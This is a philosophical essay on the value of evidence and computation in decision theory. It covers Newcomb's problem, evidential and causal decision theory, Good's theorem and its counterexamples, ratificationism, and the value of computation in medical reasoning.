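People who decline to look leave richer. Of every hundred who decline and take one box, about 99 get $1,000,000, while about 99 of every hundred who look and take both get $1,000. This comparison is the usual argument for one-boxing, applied to the earlier decision whether to look.

According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed accepts that taking both boxes is best given what the opaque box contains, but thinks this is beside the point because people who reason this way consistently end up with less. Schwarz replies that one-boxers and two-boxers faced different choices. The rich one-boxers chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the poor two-boxers chose between nothing and $1,000. First Class passengers are also richer on average than Economy passengers, but that is no reason to buy a First Class ticket.

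Both sides have developed this exchange. Ahmed, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the defence that two-boxers never had the opportunity to win more. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on their own decision, but a hidden mechanism would have made them act the same way if they had been about to decide otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual claims about which opportunities this person lacks can't use the defence. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has a causal theorist conclude that rationality shows in the wealth people create over the long run, not in the wealth they have. A two-boxer can then say that the predictor's gift of a million is not wealth that one-boxers created.

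Arntzenius also tries to turn the argument from riches against EDT. In his example, Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she hears she will win, betting on the Red Sox wins $2 and betting on the Yankees wins $1. If she hears she will lose, betting on the Red Sox loses $1 and betting on the Yankees loses $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox, and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist would ignore the announcement, bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents.

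Ahmed and Price (2012) object in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* that the example is subtly incoherent. According to Schwarz, Ahmed replies that we should judge what is foreseeable by the evidence the person has when they choose, so someone who has just heard that they will win can foresee a better return from the Red Sox. Schwarz answers that this standard already assumes EDT. He concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question, even when causal theorists use them, because the two sides disagree about which people count as facing the same choice.

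The baseball example is less damaging to EDT if Mary can refuse to hear the announcement. Before each game, she can foresee that listening will lead her to bet on the Red Sox, which is worth −$0.70, and that otherwise she will bet on the Yankees, which is worth $0.70. She would therefore pay up to $1.40 a game not to listen. Lewis mocked this behaviour, but here it protects her from a real loss. A causal theorist who expected to follow EDT after hearing the announcement would also want to avoid hearing it.

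### A purer case of managing the news

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because some other theories also favour one-boxing, for reasons unrelated to managing the news. They find paying to avoid looking less troubling than it seems, because the person is paying to stop their later self from making a choice they now consider bad. Someone who could bind themselves to taking one box whatever they saw would have no reason to pay.

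An evidential chooser refuses to look only because looking would lead them to take both boxes, so anyone who accepts EDT's reasons for one-boxing should accept the refusal too. The refusal therefore seems to add little to the case against EDT for anyone who hasn't already rejected one-boxing.

Isaacs and Levinstein therefore offer a case where no later choice is at stake. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, green for heads and red for tails, which matches the coin with probability 0.9. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too, however the coin landed. After each round his captors erase his memory. John is sure he will make the same choice every time he sees red, and he cares far more about avoiding torture than about a dollar.

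John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture should be 0.9. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and he may be seeing red only because he rigged the light earlier. The red light is then weaker evidence that he faces torture, so his credence should be lower. It should be about 0.867 in a version where the brightness of the light always differs between the rounds, which avoids a dispute about how to update when two experiences are identical. Paying is therefore good news, so EDT recommends it.

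But the captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't. The people who pay just see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare these people to a migraine sufferer who pays a forecasting company to send extra false warnings.

Defenders of EDT can't reply here that people who follow its advice end up better off. They can question the set-up, since John has lost his memory and is unsure which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that the case also works without memory loss, if John has a twin and both are sure that they will choose alike. They report that Ahmed would reserve the ostrich label for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend this, because learning that one had taken the pill would not be evidence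 that things were actually going well. Ahmed's distinction fairly limits the charge, but it doesn't explain why John should spend his dollar.

### Paying to learn who can influence you

EDT can also give people a reason to research the correlations it relies on. For example, if two people reason alike, one's choice is evidence about the other's. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* examines when someone who follows EDT would give something up to learn more about these correlations.

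Finnveden measures Alice's "acausal influence" on Bob as the probability that Bob does something given that Alice does the corresponding thing, minus the probability that he does it given that she doesn't. An influence of 1 means that her choice settles what she should expect him to do, and an influence of 0 means that her choice is no evidence about his. The influence can be above 0 even if Alice has no causal effect on Bob.

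He also assumes that nobody predicts anyone else's choice. Apart from Bob's own choice and its effects, nothing Bob can observe is more or less probable if Alice acts one way rather than another. This excludes Newcomb's problem, where Finnveden thinks the person choosing probably would want to know how good the predictor was.

In the simplest case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Suppose they think it equally likely that their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. Sending the money is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 if the influence is 0.5, and 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70 if it is 0.1. Sending it without finding out which is worth −$0.10 on average, so they would keep their money. Finding out first and sending only if the influence is high is worth $0.25 on average, minus the cost of finding out. Each would therefore pay up to 25 cents to find out, as common sense suggests.

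The result is stranger when influence runs in one direction only. Alice, Bob and Carol can each press a button that costs $1 and sends $3 to one of the others. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has the same influence on Carol, and Carol has the same on Alice. If Alice sends money to Bob, whom she influences, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, whom he influences, which does Alice no good. If she sends it to Carol, who influences her, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, who influences him. So Alice should send money to Carol, even though she has no influence over Carol.

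Finnveden then adds three buttons that give information for 10 cents each. Button *a* reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is really 1 or 0, which are equally likely. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for Bob's influence on Carol and Carol's influence on Alice, and the three answers are independent. Everyone commits in advance to a complete policy. Alice's main options are:

| Alice's policy | Cost of button | Expected payment to Carol | Expected gain from Bob | Expected value |
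|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send money to Carol regardless | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Press *a*, and send only if she can influence Bob | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Press *c*, and send only if Carol can influence her | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

If Alice uses button *a*, she saves half of her payments. But if she influences Bob, he will use the corresponding policy and send money only if he can influence Carol, so Alice's expected gain from him is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75. Even if the button were free, acting on its answer would be worth only 0.25, less than sending the money regardless.

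Button *c* also saves half her payments, but it doesn't reduce her gain. If Alice influences Bob, he will check whether the person who might influence him does. That person is Alice, so he will find that she does and send the money. Her expected gain stays at 0.5 × 3 = 1.50, and she would pay up to 50 cents for button *c*.

An evidential chooser in this position would therefore give something up to learn who can influence them, but not to learn whom they can influence. Finnveden conjectures that this also holds in larger cases, and calls the conclusion "quite wild".

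Research is safe here, unlike the look inside the box, because of the assumption that nobody predicts anybody. Finnveden proves that under this assumption, evidence may raise or lower a person's estimated influence but leaves it unchanged on average. Button *a* moves Alice's influence on Bob from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, which still average 0.5. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of the million is 0.98 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. After a look, the difference is 0 whatever the person sees, so looking is certain to remove the correlation that made one-boxing attractive.

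Alice can make a similar mistake without a predictor. If she treats her own choice as already known when she estimates Carol's influence on it, her estimate is always 0. She would then never help Carol, and by the same reasoning Bob would never help her. Finnveden guesses that she can safely take account of anything except her own choice and its effects.

### The successor an evidential chooser would build

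It is a strong assumption that people can commit to a policy in advance. Finnveden also considers people who cannot do this but can choose a successor to act for them. Suppose Alice and Bob each appoint an agent, and each agent can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can appoint an agent that never pays, or one that applies the evidential rule to its own choice using Alice's original beliefs. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will appoint an agent of the second kind, and that if she does too, the two agents will almost certainly make the same choice. She also thinks her decision about whom to appoint is no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do.

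An agent that applied the evidential rule would pay, because it would calculate that paying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 dollars. But Alice expects Bob's side to behave the same way whichever agent she appoints, so she considers the dollar wasted and appoints the agent that never pays. Finnveden infers that an evidential chooser would build a successor that helps people because of the builder's correlations, not its own. The successor would also seek evidence about who could influence its builder at the time of building.

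An evidential chooser who can't commit or appoint a successor has more reason to be careful about information. Their later self may be correlated with different people, and so help different people. They may also learn too much about their own bargaining position. For example, if two people each have a 50% chance of gaining power, they may both benefit from an understanding that whoever gains it will help the other. Once they know who has gained it, that person no longer has the same reason to help.

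### Whether there is anything to find out

It is unclear what Finnveden's buttons could reveal. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will help with probability 0.9 if she helps and 0.3 if she doesn't. She will do only one of these things, and if she helps, nothing that happens later will show whether 0.3 was right. If both choices result from fixed reasoning procedures, there may not even be a fact about what Bob would have done if Alice's procedure had given a different result. Two evidential choosers could then agree on everything that actually happens and still disagree about how strongly Alice's choice is correlated with Bob's.

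On this view, people estimate correlations using rules of thumb they have learned from other questions. People who disagree can compare how well their rules have predicted things they could check, and give more weight to the rules that did better. But this assumes that a rule that worked elsewhere will also work for two acts, only one of which will happen.

Finnveden suggests that the buttons might reveal which reasoning procedure Bob uses, or what Alice would conclude about the correlation if she thought about it for longer. The first is an ordinary fact, and Alice could reasonably pay to learn it, though she would still need judgement to estimate her influence from it. Finnveden accepts that standard probability theory handles the second kind of uncertainty badly. If there is no independent fact about the correlation, more thought can't make her estimate more accurate.

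The expected values in the table don't depend on settling this, because EDT uses only the chooser's own credences. But the answer does affect how much those credences should be trusted. The 99% figure in Newcomb's problem could rest on a long record of correct predictions, while Alice may have no comparable record for Bob. Thinking harder about Bob's reasoning is also risky, because if Alice works out what he will do, her choice is no longer evidence about it, and she is in the same position as someone who has looked inside the box.

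## The causal view: looking is valued by what it brings about

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would listen to the tip about the horse that looks unwell. Listening doesn't change the tipster's forecast, so under CDT the probability that it is favourable stays at 0.5, and listening is still worth more than betting straight away.

Skyrms argues that CDT always agrees with Good if the information is really free. This is true in many, but not all, cases where looking is a symptomatic act.

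### Skyrms's extension of Good's theorem

In one version of CDT, the value of an act depends on the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to bet, I would win". Skyrms points out that we can describe each of Savage's states by listing the conditionals that are true in it, so Good's theorem applies directly to this version.

Other versions allow for chance. Even if we fix everything outside the bettor's influence, a bet on Red Rum may still have only some chance of winning. Let the Cs be the possible consequences of an act. Skyrms's formula is:

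U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × [Σ Pr(C | A & K) × u(C, A, K)]

The part in square brackets is u(A, K). Good's proof works for this formula as long as u(A, K) stays the same whatever answer, E, the person gets. Skyrms gives two conditions that are jointly sufficient for this. The first is that learning E does not change how much the person values any consequence, so u(C, A, K & E) = u(C, A, K). The second is that learning E does not change the chance of a consequence given the act and the state, so Pr(C | A & K & E) = Pr(C | A & K).

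The plot summary that spoils a crime novel breaks the condition on values. The condition on chances would fail if the Ks specified only whether Red Rum was fit and the tip revealed that the ground was wet, since a fit horse's chance of winning may depend on the ground. But the Ks are supposed to cover everything outside the person's influence that affects the chances, so they should include the state of the ground. Skyrms therefore thinks the condition on chances holds whenever someone has applied CDT properly.

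In CDT, the free look inside Newcomb's opaque box is worth exactly zero. Let p be the person's credence that the million is there. If they decline to look, they take both boxes, which is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. If they look, they take both boxes whatever they see, and since looking can't move the money, this is worth the same amount. A causal chooser would look if offered a cent to do so and decline if it cost a cent, whereas an evidential chooser would pay up to $979,000 not to look.

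### Finkelstein's boxes

In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, Maher (1990) showed that CDT can nevertheless recommend against a free observation. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) gives a simplified version of his example. A psychologist, Professor Finkelstein, has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. A person can bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, winning 50 cents if they are right and losing $1 if they are wrong. Before deciding whether to bet, they may look in the white box but not in the black one. Finkelstein has predicted whether they will look, and if he predicted that they would, he left the coin in the black box heads up.

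We can count 50 cents as one unit of utility, so winning is worth 1, losing is worth −2 and not betting is worth 0. The bet is worthwhile only if the person's credence in heads is above two thirds. They start with a credence of 0.5 in heads and think it 50% likely that they will look.

In the published version, Finkelstein's predictions are 60% reliable. Someone who has looked and is 60% confident of heads values the bet at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and won't make it, so this reliability doesn't cause trouble by itself. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz adds that the coin in the white box is informative, and CDT then favours looking, with a value of 0.083. For a reliability of 90%, he calculates that looking is worth −0.777. But he keeps the same two credences after looking, 0.8 and 0.4, and treats them as equally likely. They average 0.6, when they would have to average 0.9 for someone who is 90% confident of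 heads given that they look.

The case works at 90% if we assume that the coin in the white box provides no evidence about the other one. Someone who looks will then be 90% confident of heads just because they have looked, so they will value the bet at 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and make it. At the start, however, they are only 50% confident of heads, and looking can't turn the coin over. At 50% confidence, looking leads to a bet worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while not looking leads to no bet, worth 0. CDT therefore recommends not looking, and a causal chooser would pay up to 25 cents to avoid looking.

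EDT instead recommends looking. Given that the person looks, the coin is probably heads up, so looking and then betting is worth 0.7. Lewis said that EDT commends the ostrich, but in this case the causal chooser avoids free evidence.

The same problem arises even when looking provides useful information. Suppose the two coins lie the same way up 80% of the time, whatever Finkelstein predicted. A person who began with even odds and took account only of the coin they saw would bet after seeing heads and refuse after seeing tails. This policy is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, so the information is useful. But someone who also takes account of having looked will still be 69% confident of heads in the black box after seeing tails in the white one. They will bet whatever they see, and the causal value of looking is again −0.5.

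People who look win the bet 90% of the time and gain 35 cents on average. A causal theorist can reply, as in the argument about riches, that Finkelstein gave these people a favourable coin. Someone who declines to look probably has a tails-up coin and would have lost money by looking and betting.

### The evidence that Skyrms's proof leaves out

Finkelstein's experiment satisfies both of Skyrms's conditions. The person values the money equally whether or not they look, and the bet and the coin together settle who wins. The proof fails because, like Good's, it assumes that a person who gets answer E will choose using Pr(K | E). They will also know that they looked, so they will use Pr(K | L & E), where L is the act of looking. In CDT, they value looking using their present credences, but they make the later choice using credences that also take into account that they looked.

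The two calculations agree if the answer makes that extra evidence irrelevant, so that Pr(K | L & E) = Pr(K | E). This is why the tip and the opaque box cause no trouble for CDT. Once the bettor has heard the forecast, their reason for wanting it is no further evidence about the horse. Once someone has seen the million, it no longer matters what the predictor thinks of people who look. The coin in the white box is not informative enough to make the extra evidence irrelevant.

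*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists consistency over time and the independence of acts and states among the requirements of Good's theorem. It credits the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld with identifying in 2009 that the dependence of states on acts is a separate reason the theorem can fail.

Unlike someone who expects to commit the gambler's fallacy, the person facing Finkelstein's boxes has no reason to distrust their future beliefs. They satisfy Skyrms's condition M, which requires that your present credence in a claim, given that your later credence in it will be x, is x. If this person is later 90% confident of heads, it will be because they looked, and their present credence in heads given that they look is 0.9. They regard the change as genuine learning but still pay to avoid it.

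According to Maher, CDT may in such cases recommend against using CDT for one's later choices, although it never recommends against free observation if the person can control those choices. He also finds that someone who knows they will go on using CDT may have a causal reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. For example, suppose the person is now 90% confident that the million is there and, after taking their boxes but before opening them, must bet $10,000 at even odds on whether it is. If they take one box, they will become more confident and bet that the million is there. At their current confidence, that bet is worth 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = $8,000. If they take both, they will bet that it isn't, which is currently worth −$8,000. Taking both boxes therefore gains $1,000 but leads to a bet worth $16,000 less.

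### A look at the rain and a note about the boxes

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives two more examples. In one, a person chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected them to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The other box is empty in each case. The person is 50% confident that the predictor expected them to look.

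Without looking, they will take the white box, which is now worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. If they look, they will become confident that the predictor expected them to look and take the black box, which is now worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. So CDT recommends not looking, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* says that this case breaks the causal form of the condition of equal answers, which requires each answer to be equally probable whether the person looked or chose straight away. But looking out of the window doesn't affect the probability of rain, so the condition fails only if each answer includes everything the person would learn, such as "it is raining and I have looked". If the answers are just "rain" and "no rain", the case instead breaks the assumption that the person learns nothing else.

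In the other example, a psychologist has worked out which box the person would take if they had no evidence favouring either. She has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Someone who saw her do it hands the person a note that names a colour, and the person is 90% confident that it is the colour of the box with the dollar. If they ignore the note, they will take the box with the dollar, so their choice is worth $1. If they read it, they will take the box it names, which has an expected value of only $0.90.

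Reading the note is not evidence about where the dollar is, so it isn't a symptomatic act like the one in Finkelstein's experiment. The assumption that fails here is that choosing now is worth as much as the best particular act available. If the person has no idea which box they will take, each box is worth $0.50 to them, but taking whichever box they would pick without reading the note is worth $1. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* notes that this assumption can fail in CDT but is harmless in EDT, where taking the black box without reading the note is itself evidence that the dollar is there. An evidential chooser would still refuse the note, because $1 is more than $0.90.

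Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore what they have observed doesn't apply here. Someone who has read the note can still take either box, but they may not know which one they would have taken without it.

The same source calls Skyrms's argument "hand-wavy" and suggests that it is fallacious. But the algebra is sound, and it covers every case in which the person learns only the answer and the act they would choose without it is fixed. The claim that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general is too strong.

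### Requiring a choice that one could stand by

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes to repair CDT with a requirement that philosophers had introduced for a different problem. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case, a person can press a button that kills all psychopaths. They would like to live in a world without psychopaths and are confident they aren't one, but they think only a psychopath would press the button. CDT may recommend pressing it. Yet once the person supposes they will press it, they should expect to die.

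To describe this kind of instability, we need the causal value of one act on the supposition that the person has chosen another:

U(X | Y) = Σ Pr(K | Y) × u(X, K)

An act X is ratifiable if, on the supposition that the person chooses X, no alternative Y has a higher value than X. In symbols, U(Y | X) is never greater than U(X | X). Dziurosz-Serafinowicz defends principled ratificationism, the rule that it is never rational to choose an act that isn't ratifiable.

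He proves that free looking is always ratifiable for a sophisticated chooser. The proof is Good's, with every probability conditional on looking. Let A* be the final act that the person would choose without looking. On the supposition that they look, the two options are worth:

Looking = Σ Pr(E | L) × [max over A of Σ Pr(K | L & E) × u(A, K)]

Not looking = Σ Pr(E | L) × [Σ Pr(K | L & E) × u(A*, K)]

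The weights are the same, and A* is available after each answer, so looking is worth at least as much as not looking. The person now maximizes value in the later choice using the same credences they use to assess looking, which removes the mismatch in Skyrms's proof.

The results for Finkelstein's boxes at 90% are:

| | Supposing the person looks | Before they decide | Supposing they don't look |
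|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Look, then bet | 0.7 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Don't look, don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary CDT uses the middle column and rejects looking. If we suppose that the person looks, looking is worth 0.7 and not looking 0, so looking is ratifiable. If we suppose that they don't look, not looking is worth 0 and looking −1.7, so not looking is ratifiable too. Principled ratificationism therefore doesn't rule out either option.

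### Two assumptions that conflict

The figure of 0.1 in the table conflicts with one of Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's seven assumptions. His fourth is that looking is evidence about the states, so Pr(K | L) differs from Pr(K). His fifth is that choosing without looking (N) is no evidence about them, so Pr(K | N) = Pr(K).

These can't both be true if the person must either look or not look and isn't already certain which they will do. By the law of total probability:

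Pr(K) = Pr(L) × Pr(K | L) + Pr(N) × Pr(K | N)

If Pr(K | N) equals Pr(K), then so must Pr(K | L). In the 90% case, the credence of 0.5 in heads must be the average of the credence given looking, 0.9, and the credence given not looking, so the latter must be 0.1.

The main result holds without the fifth assumption, which Dziurosz-Serafinowicz uses to simplify the value of not looking on the supposition that the person looks. But someone who hasn't looked will know that they haven't, and will choose A* using Pr(K | N), whatever that is. The proof requires only that A* be a single act that would also be available after looking. The value of A* is then still an average over Pr(K | L), and it can't exceed the value of choosing the best act for each answer. The fourth assumption isn't needed either, because if looking is no evidence about the states, the result is Good's theorem.

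Some of his other results do depend on the fifth assumption. In his 60% example, he calculates that looking is worth 0.083 on the supposition that the person doesn't look, compared with 0 for not looking. He concludes that not looking isn't ratifiable, so the person must look. But their credence in heads given that they don't look should be 0.4, not 0.5. With this correction, looking is worth about −0.033 on that supposition, so not looking is ratifiable.

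His broader claim, that declining free evidence can be unratifiable, is still correct. Suppose Finkelstein is 60% reliable and the two coins lie the same way up 90% of the time. Someone who looks will bet if they see heads and refuse if they see tails. Given that they don't look, looking would be worth 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.24, more than the 0 they get by not looking.

### How much the repair achieves

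Principled ratificationism forbids acts that aren't ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz infers that looking is always permissible, but this follows only if every ratifiable act is permissible. Many people would want a further rule for choosing among the ratifiable acts. Skyrms mentions Harper's proposal to choose the one with the highest prior expected utility. With Finkelstein's boxes at 90%, the causal chooser who follows this rule again doesn't look, because not looking has an expected utility of 0 and looking has −0.5.

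Another approach compares how strongly each act supports itself. Following Gallow, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz defines an act's "improvement news" as its advantage over the alternative, supposing that the person chooses it. The improvement news of looking is 0.7. Under his fifth assumption, the improvement news of not looking would be 0.5, so a rule that favoured the act with the better improvement news would recommend looking. But with the correct credence of 0.1, the improvement news of not looking is 1.7, and the same rule recommends against looking. He leaves open whether more developed versions of ratificationism always permit looking at free evidence, and this case suggests that some of them won't.

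The repair doesn't help with the note about the boxes either. If we suppose that the person reads the note, reading it is worth $0.90, but not reading it would have been worth $1, so reading isn't ratifiable. This doesn't contradict the proof, which also assumes that the final acts are no evidence about the states. That assumption fails here, because the act that the person would choose without the note varies with where the dollar is. In the rain case, by contrast, looking and not looking are both ratifiable.

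Requiring ratifiable acts also has a well-known drawback, which is that some choices don't include any. Suppose that in Egan's case, pressing the button is worth 10 if the person is not a psychopath and −100 if they are, and doing nothing is worth 0. If pressing would make them 90% confident that they are a psychopath, its value given that they press is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so pressing isn't ratifiable. But given that they do nothing, they are almost certainly not a psychopath and pressing is worth nearly 10, so doing nothing isn't ratifiable either. Principled ratificationism forbids both, although doing nothing seems clearly better.

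This can't happen when the only question is whether to accept free information and the assumptions of the proof hold, since looking is then always ratifiable. But someone who adopts the requirement for that reason needs to explain why it shouldn't apply to other choices, where it can give poor advice even if there is a ratifiable act. Skyrms describes a choice among three shells, where a very good predictor has placed money according to which shell they expect the person to choose:

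| Prediction | Shell 1 | Shell 2 | Shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shell 2 | 0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | 0 | $200 | $20 |

Someone who supposes they will choose shell 2 would rather have shell 3, and vice versa. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, so the rule requires the person to take ten cents, although people who choose shell 2 or 3 nearly always get at least $10.

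## The view that thinking is an act with a price

The bettor could work out Red Rum's odds from what they already know instead of listening to a tipster. Half an hour of calculation may change their credence in a win, and so whether they bet, just as a tip may. It seems natural to value the calculation in the same way as the tip, by how much better the bettor can expect to choose afterwards, minus what they give up by spending the half-hour on it.

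The obstacle to this view is logical omniscience, the standard assumption that a rational agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. Such an agent provably never benefits from calculating. Proponents of the view drop this assumption and try to keep the rest of decision theory.

### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Good used the term "dynamic probability" for credences that change through thought alone. A chess player may give White a 60% chance of winning, analyse the position for ten minutes, and then give White a 90% chance, although no piece has moved. Good's original theorem is about someone who learns the answer to a question and conditionalizes on it. It doesn't cover the chess player, since there may be no statement that sums up what the player learned in those ten minutes.

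Skyrms proves that the theorem holds without such a statement, as long as the person trusts their later credences in the sense of condition M. The change of mind can come from a tip, a glimpse or a sudden insight.

Suppose the bettor has a credence of 0.5 that Red Rum will win, and expects the sums to move it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. Under condition M, they already think the horse has an 80% chance of winning if the sums lead them to 0.8, and a 20% chance if the sums lead them to 0.2. A $1 bet at even money is worth $0 to them now. At 0.8 it would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = $0.60 and they would make it, while at 0.2 they would not bet. Doing the sums is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = $0.30 before costs. A tip that moved their credence in the same way would be worth the same amount.

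For the general proof, let V(p) be the expected utility of the best available act for someone with credence p. Then:

Average of V(later credence) ≥ V(average later credence) = V(present credence)

The left side is the value of thinking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because V is convex, as Ramsey saw, and the equality follows from condition M. Skyrms gives the argument for any finite number of states and acts. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends Good's theorem to uncertain evidence, as Graves did, but by a different method.

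The average on the left must be conditional on the person doing the thinking. If deciding to do the sums were evidence about the horse, that average could differ from the person's present credence, and the problem with Finkelstein's boxes would arise again. If the decision is not evidence about the horse, evidential and causal choosers assign the same value to doing the sums.

### When a change of mind is not learning

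Some changes of mind violate condition M. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who believes that the sirens' song will make him stop thinking the rocks are dangerous. His present credence in the danger, conditional on his later credence falling below 0.1, is still much higher than 0.1. So he sensibly arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to steer if he does. A bettor who longs to bet and expects to talk themselves into it by thinking long enough has the same reason to avoid thinking.

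A bookmaker can exploit someone who violates condition M. Suppose a bettor has a credence of 0.5 that Red Rum will win, but is sure that half an hour's thought will raise it to 0.7. The bettor now considers 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Red Rum wins, so they will sell one to the bookmaker at that price. Half an hour later they consider 70 cents fair and will buy it back. They lose 20 cents whether or not the horse wins, even though the bookmaker knew nothing that they didn't. Skyrms reports that, in simple cases like this one, satisfying condition M is necessary and sufficient to avoid such losses.

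The bettor should move to 0.7 immediately, without doing the calculation. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." So a calculation can be worth doing only if its result is uncertain beforehand.

The condition requires the bettor to know how good they are at sums, but they don't have to be good at them. If they know that only 60% of the horses they rate at 0.8 win, they should expect to end up with a probability of 0.6, not 0.8, after giving a horse that rating.

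### What a piece of calculation is worth

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) trace the idea of assigning a value to a calculation to a 1968 paper by Matheson, who borrowed it from the theory of the value of information. Good independently proposed it the same year as a way for chess programs to decide which moves to examine. He also distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores the resources that reasoning uses, from Type II rationality, which accounts for them.

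Computer scientists define the value of computation as how much a further calculation is expected to improve the agent's choice of act, minus the cost of that calculation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a stricter definition from Russell and Wefald (1991), which assumes that the agent will continue optimally afterwards and subtracts the cost of the whole sequence of calculations.

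Suppose an agent rates the best act so far at 10 and a rival at 8, and a calculation will show that the rival is worth either 14 or 2. The two results must be equally likely, or the agent would not now rate the rival at 8.

| Result of the calculation | Probability | Act chosen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is worth 14 | 0.5 | Rival | 14 |
| Rival is worth 2 | 0.5 | Original favourite | 10 |

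The average is 12, and acting immediately is worth 10, so the calculation adds 2 before any deduction for doing it. If the deduction is 0.5, the net gain is 1.5 and the agent should calculate. If the deduction is more than 2, the agent should take the favourite straight away.

A calculation that would show the rival to be worth either 9 or 7 has no value, because the agent would choose the favourite in both cases. Examining the favourite can also help. If a calculation will show the favourite to be worth either 13 or 7, the agent will keep it in the first case and switch to the rival in the second, for an average of 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 8 = 10.5. That calculation is worth 0.5, less than the 2 for examining the rival.

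The value of thinking about one option can also depend on another option whose value the agent already knows. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between three acts. The first is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 1.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. Finding out the true value of either uncertain act reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the third act is worth 0, checking only the first act brings an expected gain of 0.25 before the deduction, and checking only the second brings none, because the agent would choose it even at 0.25. If the third act is worth 1, checking the first still brings 0.25, but checking the second now brings 0.375, because the agent can choose the third act if the second turns out to be worth 0.25. Hay and colleagues confirm that the best act to check first changes in the same way even when the agent may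 check both.

They also distinguish thinking about an act from trying it. A doctor who tries a bad treatment harms a patient, but a chess player who imagines a bad move loses only the time spent imagining it. Search methods designed for real trials therefore spend too little effort on options that look poor.

### A patient who can't wait for the answer

In medicine, taking time to think can harm a patient by delaying treatment. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, separates the value of a result from the cost of the reasoning that produces it. He defines the net value of a computation as the value it adds to the result minus the reasoning cost it adds. He argues that a rough method may therefore have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even for someone who would always prefer the complete analysis if reasoning had no cost.

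Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, apply this to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. If she is in failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator quickly, or she risks cardiac arrest. If she isn't, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of a fatal disease such as pneumonia. The doctors should use the ventilator if the probability of failure is above a certain threshold.

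The computer advising the doctors already has the patient's symptoms and a network of medical probabilities. Together these determine the probability of respiratory failure, but calculating it can take a long time. Until the calculation is finished, it could produce any of a range of probabilities. If the doctors had to act immediately, they should use the average of that range, as condition M also implies.

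Horvitz and colleagues recommend stopping the calculation as soon as no amount of further calculation has an expected benefit greater than the harm from the delay, which can be long before the final answer is available. Suppose the doctors should use the ventilator if the probability of failure is above 0.3, and the computer has so far established that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.7. The doctors should use the ventilator now, since further calculation could not change the decision.

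In a test on an intensive-care network with 37 variables, the calculation consisted of 144 smaller problems that took about 12 seconds each, or nearly half an hour in total. In a typical run, the gap between the upper and lower limits on the probability halved about every 36 seconds. With some of the utilities the researchers tried, the probability crossed the threshold well before the end. The method requires a reasonable forecast of how quickly the limits will narrow, which the researchers obtained from earlier runs.

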